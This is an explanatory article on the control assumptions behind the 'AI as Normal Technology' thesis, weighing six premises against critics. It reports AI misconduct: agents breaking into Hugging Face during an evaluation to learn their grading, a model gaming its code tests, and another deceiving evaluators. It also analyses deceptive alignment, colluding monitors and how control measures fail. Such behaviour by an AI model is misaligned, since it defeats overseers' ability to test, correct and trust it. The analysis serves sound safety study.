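# Controllability assumptions behind the AI-as-normal-technology thesis

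## What is the AI-as-normal-technology thesis?

The AI-as-normal-technology thesis is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that people can and should keep it under control by normal means, such as sector-by-sector regulation, ordinary safety engineering and gradual adoption. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, set out the view in a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They had already written a book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and ran a newsletter of the same name. By September 2025 they had renamed the newsletter after the essay, which they described as the most influential thing either of them had done, and were expanding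 the essay into a book for publication in 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against the view that AI will become a superintelligence, an autonomous agent far more capable than people that may escape their control. The best-known recent version of this view is the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as most people describe it, an incoherent idea. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think the danger comes when capability turns into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and that people can prevent this.

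"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI systems are tools and that comparing them to a humanlike mind is inaccurate. The prediction is that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The prescription is that governments and firms should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, and that keeping control of AI does not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

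This mixture makes the thesis harder to test than a plain forecast. If AI did great damage because governments had neglected their defences, the prediction would be wrong, but the prescription might still have been sound. Narayanan and Kapoor do make some testable predictions, for instance that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, and that a growing share of human work will be overseeing AI.

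### From invention to diffusion

The economic part of the thesis rests on four successive steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require changes to firms' structure, social norms and law.

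Different obstacles slow each step, and a breakthrough in methods removes few of them. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, lists several: researchers herd around popular ideas, products are less reliable than the underlying model's capabilities would suggest, users need time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms change slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as their historical model. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they recount that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This was partly due to inertia, but factory owners who did electrify also gained little until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the logic of the production line. The redesign required new forms of workplace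 organisation and process control, which firms could develop only by experiment. It also required different hiring and training, since workers now had more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. A company can release a new model to everyone on the internet in an afternoon, but people still need time to change their habits and workflows. They cite Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are a poor guide to use today, but the distinction between access and use doesn't depend on them. The electrification analogy is weaker support than it may seem, because one technology's history doesn't determine how fast another spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the resemblance as a starting assumption, which they would keep unless there were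 specific evidence against it.

### What "normal" does not mean

The essay's title misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained what they had not meant by the title.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of "AI as Normal Technology," so "normal" does not mean mundane or weak. They also place their expectations about AI's effect on work at the more aggressive end of the range of views among economists who study the subject.

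Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. Powerful technologies from the car to social media have had social consequences that nobody could predict from the technology itself. AI companions and the chatbot-related delusional episodes that the press calls "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had thought imminent had not materialised by the time of the guide. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about the technology but not about its social effects. They conclude that AI is a more serious challenge for policymakers than a predictable technology would be, because institutions will have to react to effects they could not foresee.

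A third misreading was that the thesis depends on AI progress slowing down. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, and Narayanan and Kapoor told its new sympathisers that they might not have understood it. The two expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Evidence that new capabilities cause large effects without passing through the slow steps of deployment would count against the thesis much more heavily than impressive test results or solved problems, which are not enough to refute it.

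In the guide, they reduce the thesis to a causal claim: a long chain of causes connects a gain in capability to its effect on society, and benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim", almost a tautology, and it is hard to dispute that such a chain exists. Most of the disagreement over safety is about the stronger claim that people will use those points of intervention well enough and soon enough.

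### Separate arguments for the economy and for safety

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are "largely different". The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment (roughly, giving the system itself the right goals), and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that a reader may coherently accept one and reject the other.

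The journalist Derek Thompson is such a reader. He agreed with them about jobs, citing average growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable to automation. He disagreed on safety, pointing to cyberattacks and biological risks, and argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026). They wrote that their case about the labour market depends on the speed of diffusion, while their case about deliberate harm depends on the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on how well society can prepare.

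They also granted that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital that wants to use AI must test it, train staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal using AI to attack the hospital can skip all of that. Decades of slow diffusion would therefore be good evidence for the economic argument but almost no evidence that society can cope with misuse.

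The two arguments overlap in places. Both assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so a reader who rejects that premise has reason to doubt both. The safety argument also draws on slow adoption when it addresses AI systems that misbehave without a malicious user. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try systems in minor roles and drop the unreliable ones before trusting any with consequential decisions.

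### Terms

The safety debate depends on several distinctions that the single word "alignment" tends to blur.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | An AI system does what its developer or user means it to do, whether or not that aim is good. | An assistant told to tidy an inbox archives old newsletters and leaves the unpaid bills alone. |
| Harm refusal | A model's trained tendency to decline requests it judges harmful, even when its user wants them carried out. | A chatbot declines to write software for locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom. |
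| Control | Keeping an AI system's effects acceptable by limits, checks and monitoring around it, whatever its goals are. | A bank's AI agent cannot send a payment above a set sum until an employee approves it. |
| Misuse | Harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI. | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. |
| Misalignment | AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. | An AI playing a boat-racing game circles endlessly to collect points and never finishes the race. |
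| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. | A firm downloads a model and retrains it on its own computers, out of the developer's sight. |
| Nonproliferation | Policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. | A government bans the export of advanced AI chips to certain countries. |
| Resilience | The capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, adapt and recover. | A hospital hit by a cyberattack restores its records from backups and keeps treating patients. |

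The fraudster's email shows how much the first two terms differ. A model that writes it exactly as asked has done what its user intended but failed at harm refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor use "alignment" for both. When they discuss misuse, they use the word for the training that teaches models to refuse. When they discuss misalignment, they define the problem by the intent of the "developer or user" and set other definitions aside. Because the two differ, someone who doubts that trained refusals will hold may still believe that models can reliably follow instructions, and the reverse is also possible.

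Control depends on the safeguards around a system, so it can succeed where both kinds of alignment have failed. The bank's payment limit works the same way against a confused agent, a deceptive one and one that a thief has hijacked. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary institutions can manage AI without a breakthrough in alignment. For similar reasons, they prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power.

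### Limits the authors set

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that military AI is an area of concern, but they exclude it from the essay because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics, which would need a deeper analysis. This is a large exclusion because armed forces have some of the strongest reasons of any institution to adopt AI quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what they regard as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. A median forecast leaves room for much worse outcomes, and people who worry about AI catastrophe often base their arguments on those outcomes. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster, for example, is compatible with a reassuring median. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can soundly estimate the probability of such outcomes, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They ask policymakers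 to prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

The essay looks only as far ahead as a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and people still direct it. It says "We do not know" about what follows. It compares its outlook to that of observers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy but could not have foreseen computers.

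It has become less clear where that horizon lies. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. He gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, as a possible cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

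### The authors' position in November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, events had led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise parts of their safety argument. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in September that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, before any wide deployment. This changed the thesis, which had located risk in deployment. They now described the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem, though they still expected additional spending on control to achieve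 more than additional spending on alignment.

On 10 November, Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), plots responses to AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Defenders of existing professions and procedures do the opposite. The three researchers find that few people take both seriously, and they place STABL in that quadrant. In medicine, for example, they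 accept that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, and they want to know how regulators could make trials faster.

Proponents of the thesis expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond model training and access restrictions. They favour a broad range of defences, "of which alignment is only one part". They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central".

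## How is AI supposed to stay under control without an alignment breakthrough?

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", relying on the safety argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

### From capability to power to loss of control

The argument starts from a diagram with two arrows, one from rising AI capability to rising AI power and the other from power to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, so they think preventing a loss of control requires breaking one of those links.

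People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power. They therefore focus on preventing loss of control once a system is powerful, using alignment to stop it from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "precisely the opposite". They are sceptical of alignment and want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

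A model may be able to write a flawless payment instruction, but it has no power over a company's money until someone connects it to the bank account. Permissions, passwords, budgets and machinery lie outside the model, and people decide whether to give it access to them.

The diagram doesn't show whether people are the only source of an AI system's power. A system that could talk an employee into sharing a password, or break into a server on its own, would gain power that nobody had given it. How much a system's capability adds to its power therefore depends partly on how good it is at persuasion and hacking.

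### The six premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present the essay as a worldview and do not set out its safety argument step by step. Put in order, the argument has six premises:

1. People who use AI remain roughly a match for AI acting alone.
2. Checks that fall between full delegation and human approval of every step are enough to keep AI systems under control.
3. AI systems have to prove themselves in minor tasks before organisations trust them with consequential ones.
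4. Poorly controlled AI does not pay, and regulation fills the gaps that markets leave.
5. Deception by AI systems is an engineering problem that developers can manage.
6. Defences outside the AI system catch what the other safeguards miss.

None of the six premises requires developers to give AI the right goals, although some may assume that alignment is easy in a narrower sense. Premises 2 to 6 describe layers of protection, so AI could stay under control even if one layer failed. Premise 1 matters more because the other five depend on it. A system that far outmatched the people and tools checking it could get past every layer.

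### Premise 1: people using AI are a match for AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They grant that human abilities have limits, notably speed. In chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than to play the computer's move. But they think such speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with narrow tools, and people keep control of the whole system.

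Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Control depends heavily on this prediction being right, because a system that could persuade its overseers would make most other checks worthless. They find existing tests of AI persuasion uninformative. In one study they discuss, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model, but the people had nothing at stake. In another test, the model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which is something people often do anyway.

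The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group sees no reason why the limit of performance should lie at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting skill, but specially selected amateurs later surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that they had never treated human ability as fixed, because better tools, including AI, keep raising it. They think that in forecasting, unlike in chess, massive computation brings no decisive advantage.

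Their answer makes the premise more plausible, but people can match an AI's performance without controlling it. For example, a person who always defers to a chess program plays as well as the program but has no control over the game. To stay in charge, people must be able to recognise and reject an AI's bad advice, and they need tools about as strong as the system they are checking. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are across fields, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. A lead in cybersecurity alone could be enough to defeat many of the other safeguards.

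### Premise 2: checks between the extremes are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways of keeping AI safe and give both a very limited role. At one extreme, developers train a model well and let it make its own safety decisions while it runs. At the other, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect constant approval to fail because it removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the approver starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

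"AI as Normal Technology" draws most of its preferred checks from safety engineering and cybersecurity. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. Before the launch, auditors test how well the agent does the job. Under the principle of least privilege, the hospital gives the agent access only to the ordering system, so it cannot read patient records. Monitoring software alerts a manager when an order looks unusual. A circuit breaker stops all orders once spending passes a daily limit, and a fail-safe then returns the hospital to its standard order list. Each order stays reversible for an hour. The manager keeps control of the process while reviewing only a handful of orders a day.

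Narayanan and Kapoor add newer techniques from AI safety research, such as using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe and having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They argue that this research has produced "a great abundance of ideas" for reducing accidents, and that it looks like a failure only to people who expect it to guarantee that a superintelligence will share human values.

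The hospital's checks work because someone can describe a bad order in advance and there is time to cancel it. Many valuable tasks are harder to check. A harmful change hidden in a large program may look like any other change, and nobody can recall data once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Companies also have to install the checks. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called for investment in better control methods, in turning known methods into usable tools, and in organisational changes to ensure that companies adopt them.

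The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. To explain why control would later fail, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry that their employees might work for the enemy. The group compares alignment to that concern about loyalty.

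This analogy works only if AI becomes as capable an opponent as Mossad, which anyone who accepts premise 1 will doubt. The AI Futures Project concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". The two sides therefore disagree about premise 2 largely because they disagree about premise 1.

### Premise 3: AI systems must earn trust in minor tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor use this premise to answer the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, the paperclip maximiser, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to survive. They ask readers to imagine a robot whose owner sends it to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would immediately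 shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took orders this literally would fail in some minor job long before anyone trusted it with a major one. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

The argument is strong when applied to systems that are clumsy in every setting, but weaker for systems that do well in trials and badly afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself contains an example of the second kind. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know when a prediction would be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case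 to explain why AI spreads slowly in medicine, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass its trial and reach patients.

Organisations also have to run the trials. The AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after an update that the group says nobody had tested. Developers also replace their models often, so even a careful organisation may be running a different version a year later from the one it came to trust.

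The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a further gap, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, when a system is supposed to earn trust. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless see it as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is a milder claim than premise 3. It means that unproven systems may sometimes do consequential things but that the early failures will be small enough to learn from, although someone still has to act on the warning.

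### Premise 4: poorly controlled AI does not pay

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, with regulation strengthening both the incentive and the ability to keep them in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think markets alone will not always make companies keep AI safe. In meatpacking, mining and steamboat travel, companies competed by cutting corners on safety, which harmed workers and customers. These races ended once regulators made poor safety expensive for the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar races in AI, and want regulators to deal with them sector by sector.

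For this to work, people must be able to trace harm to the product that caused it. This is fairly easy after a car crash but much harder with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor cite both cases and expect some uses of AI to resemble social media.

A system can also be poorly controlled without seeming error prone to customers. An agent that works well almost every time but does something disastrous once in a million tasks could be very profitable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. The market may punish such failures only after the damage is done, and perhaps not at all if the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

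Narayanan and Kapoor recognise one version of this problem. If a single company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would not undo the damage. They propose preventing such concentrations of power, so the premise also depends on governments keeping markets competitive. The AI Futures Project adds that armed forces rely on AI from civilian companies, so military rivalry could keep governments from regulating those companies properly. If so, setting military AI aside weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about civilian AI.

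### Premise 5: deception is an engineering problem

A deceptively aligned system behaves well during testing and early use, then causes harm once it has acquired enough power. If such systems are possible, a good record in minor tasks proves little, so premise 3 depends on premise 5.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that deception happens, and researchers had already observed some forms of it in leading models when the two wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. But they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to address during development and throughout deployment. They argue that advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself, and that developers have advantages over the systems they test. For instance, developers can examine a model's internal workings, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that the value of this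 depends on how the model is built and how much developers invest in understanding it.

Calling AI control an engineering problem suggests that people can solve it by testing models, finding faults and fixing them. Deception interferes with that process because a deceptive model may behave better when it is under test. If developers then find no deception, they may have removed it or merely failed to detect it. They need a detection method that does not rely on the model's behaviour alone and that improves as fast as the models do.

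The AI Futures Project argues that using AI to catch deceptive AI offers no defence if the systems on both sides are misaligned, because they could make a deal with each other. It grants that defence might be possible if some systems were aligned and others were not. Premise 5 therefore also requires at least some AI that developers can trust to report honestly on other AI. This could be a simple system trained only for this task, which is much less than Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents want from alignment, but it is still a requirement on how a model behaves.

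### Premise 6: defences outside the system catch the rest

Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defence against misalignment, as against misuse, "downstream" of the AI system, at the points where it could do damage. Email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block malicious websites, and companies train their staff to recognise fraud. These defences don't depend on who is behind the attack, so they should also work against a rogue AI. Financial controls and safety regulations add more protection around consequential decisions.

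But a human fraudster usually has to get in from outside, whereas a company's own AI agent, if misaligned, may already have passwords and permission to use its systems. An email filter does not stop an agent from misusing a database that the company has told it to manage, so the company has to rely on the internal limits and monitoring of premise 2.

Downstream defences also need time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor note that protections against phishing developed over decades against human attackers. The premise requires governments, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure to adapt these protections before AI-enabled attacks outpace them. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought more capable agents could plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and they called for urgent action to favour defenders.

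### Catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk"

If the six premises hold, catastrophic misalignment is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor also say policymakers should treat it as a speculative risk, meaning one where there is "epistemic uncertainty about whether or not the true risk is zero".

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate one kind of uncertainty with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further measurements settled the question. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is expressing another kind of uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor call stochastic. Much of it comes from events that have not yet happened, so further observation is unlikely to remove it.

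Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as a possible asteroid impact, as a risk that research could confirm or rule out. The paperclip scenario, for example, rests on assumptions about how AI systems work and how people deploy them, which research can test. Meanwhile, they object to policies that restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think such beliefs make a much weaker case for requiring a licence to develop certain AI models than for publicly funding defences.

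The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war by 2050, with a quarter of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus below 16% and a quarter above 40%. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of either disaster at 0% or 100%, and in both cases facts nobody yet knows could decide the outcome. The group accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor have no precise model for some risks they take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust.

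The AI Futures Project's other objection is that calling a risk speculative leads people to neglect it, acting as if they were certain of safety when they are very uncertain. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others noted that most alarming forecasts do not come true and expected this one to fail as well. The group thinks that the "speculative" label encourages the second attitude.

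In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to rebut these objections point by point and wrote that the reply mostly talked past them.

Their distinction reflects a real difference. Nuclear weapons exist, and nobody doubts that people could start a nuclear war with them, whereas in 2025 it was reasonable to doubt whether an AI system could take over the world at all. Research can help to answer that question, which is a good reason to fund it. But we cannot infer from the distinction how large the risk is or how long governments can safely wait. When the danger from the asteroid YR4 was still speculative, astronomers kept measuring its orbit until they knew whether it would hit Earth.

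The asteroid is also a poor analogy by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standards. As they emphasise more than most writers, the danger from AI depends on what developers build and how organisations use it, whereas the asteroid's course did not depend on anything people did while they were measuring it. Even if researchers found no danger in today's systems, they would not know what developers will build next.

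The charge of neglect is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on AI risks, early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which would help against misaligned AI. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the essay argues that any preparation made now for a later superintelligence would be mistargeted, but Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* authors set out their shared views in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that safety cannot rely on model training alone and that AI should not autonomously control critical systems.

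The objection has more force where the two sides' policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing open models would strengthen resilience if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously with such measures for now, while preparing to change course. Calling catastrophic misalignment speculative helps to justify that choice, but fully justifying it requires a judgement about how likely and how bad the catastrophe would be, and they decline to estimate the likelihood.

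The Hugging Face break-in showed that misalignment can have effects in the outside world, but whether it could become catastrophic is still an open question. Kapoor and Narayanan continue to reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They prefer to prepare for specific dangers, and they now consider autonomous cyberattacks an urgent one.

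## Which version of easy alignment does the thesis presuppose?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will work well, and they designed their safety argument not to depend on it. But they also expect firms to hand more and more work to AI systems, and firms will do so only if the systems mostly carry out the work as intended. Whether they therefore assume, without saying so, that alignment is easy depends on what "easy" means. Writers on AI use the word for at least five claims, which differ in who has to do the work, how much effort and money it takes, and how capable AI can become before the claim is false.

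### Five claims about easy alignment

The boldest claim is alignment by default, which holds that developers need only scale up ordinary training and avoid setting plainly bad goals to get systems that do what people mean, however capable the systems become. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) includes a strict version as level 1 of a scale that sorts possible futures by the technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform society. The scale runs from level 1, where even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions, to level 10, where alignment is impossible in principle.

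Some people use "alignment by default" in a weaker sense that does involve effort. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that intent alignment is "basically happening", because further training keeps making models better at following their developers' intent. He still wants developers to take the obvious precautions, but thinks existing tools will probably be enough. One of his examples is an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained simple detectors to recognise when a model was lying. They then trained the model with a reward based on those detectors, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The result surprised Garriga-Alonso, because the model might have learned to fool the detectors instead.

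A different claim is that alignment is cheap for anyone. Whoever runs a model, whether or not they developed it, can make it reliably pursue an aim of their choosing for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. This holds for models up to the capability of the best one they can get. Inchul Yum came close to this claim in 2024. According to Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Yum argued that agents built around language models would be simpler to align, and that this would make it easier for malicious actors to use them for harm. Yum concluded that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe. Kirk-Giannini doubts this conclusion.

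Alignment by default could hinder criminals, whereas alignment that anyone can do easily would help them. Garriga-Alonso thinks models learn what is good and bad from their training text, and that further training soon tips them towards the good. If so, a criminal has to work against the model's own tendencies. Garriga-Alonso describes Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, as so strongly aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful.

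Expert alignment is the claim that specialist developers can align their systems if they keep paying for the research. It sets no fixed limit on capability, but the cost may rise as systems improve. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He recalled that nobody could be sure in advance that models would stay aligned as developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some early models trained heavily this way worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations.

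Part of the effort goes into studying failures. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers try to produce misalignment in small artificial settings, where they can measure whether a remedy works. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less comfortable than Leike with the pace. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

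Some researchers believe that alignment is easy only up to about human level. They think developers can align a system as long as people can judge its work, but that their methods fail once its abilities far exceed people's. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, holds part of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned".

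Martin puts the limit just after level 3 of his scale. Up to that point, developers need only human feedback, plus AI-generated imitations of it to cover unusual cases. Beyond it, he follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra in assuming that a system that understands its situation and gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to satisfy its raters instead of pursuing the intended goal. A sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, adds that alignment becomes harder to verify further up the scale.

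Discussions often fail to distinguish these claims. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's optimistic 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" argued that even if AI came to think too fast for people to supervise directly, it would still be easy to "instill our values" in it. The passage, quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, sets no limit on capability and leaves open whether this would be easy for everyone or only for experts.

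In a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Sam Marks agreed that developers have advantages over AI that nobody has over another person. They can look inside the system, control what it sees in training, and experiment to find which methods work best. But he could not tell whether Belrose and Pope were discussing AI much smarter than the smartest people, which worried him most, or AI that was not much smarter. He too was "very optimistic" about the latter.

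Narayanan and Kapoor's version is control without alignment. It is not strictly a claim about alignment, but it leads to the same conclusion as the other versions, that people need no technical breakthrough. The organisation that deploys a system provides most of the control through permissions, monitoring and limits, which it has to set up again for each new use. These measures work until people and their tools can no longer match the system.

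### The five claims and the text

The table compares the five claims with the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The middle column reports what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and the right-hand column is interpretation.

| Claim | What Narayanan and Kapoor write | Does the thesis need the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Some design decisions are "more likely to lead to misalignment than others". | No. They expect bad designs to produce misaligned systems. |
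| Cheap alignment for anyone | Motivated adversaries "can train their own AI tools" for attacks. | Not to show that AI stays under control, but their account of misuse assumes it for some tasks. |
| Expert alignment | Alignment has been "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models. | Yes, in a reduced form: developers must be able to make systems do useful work as intended. |
| Easy up to human level | AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. | The thesis assumes that AI stays within the range where this claim would hold. |
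| Control without alignment | The primary defence against misalignment lies "downstream". | Yes. This is the official basis of the safety argument. |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject alignment by default most clearly in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, which they wrote with the philosopher Seth Lazar. They recall that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was already good enough to write homework essays. But such models didn't reach ordinary consumers because they tended to repeat the prejudices in their training data. A prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to make GPT-3 produce prejudiced text. Shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense.

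Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit ChatGPT's success to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. They say this method "very substantially solved" the problem of offensive output and created a multi-billion-dollar industry, but is hard to get right. They are claiming that experts can align a model for a limited purpose, protecting ordinary users from accidental harm.

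The essay's position on human-level AI is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI is "much more tractable" if they are right that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it. Marks was optimistic about roughly the same range of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have little reason to ask whether alignment gets harder beyond that range.

### What control borrows from alignment

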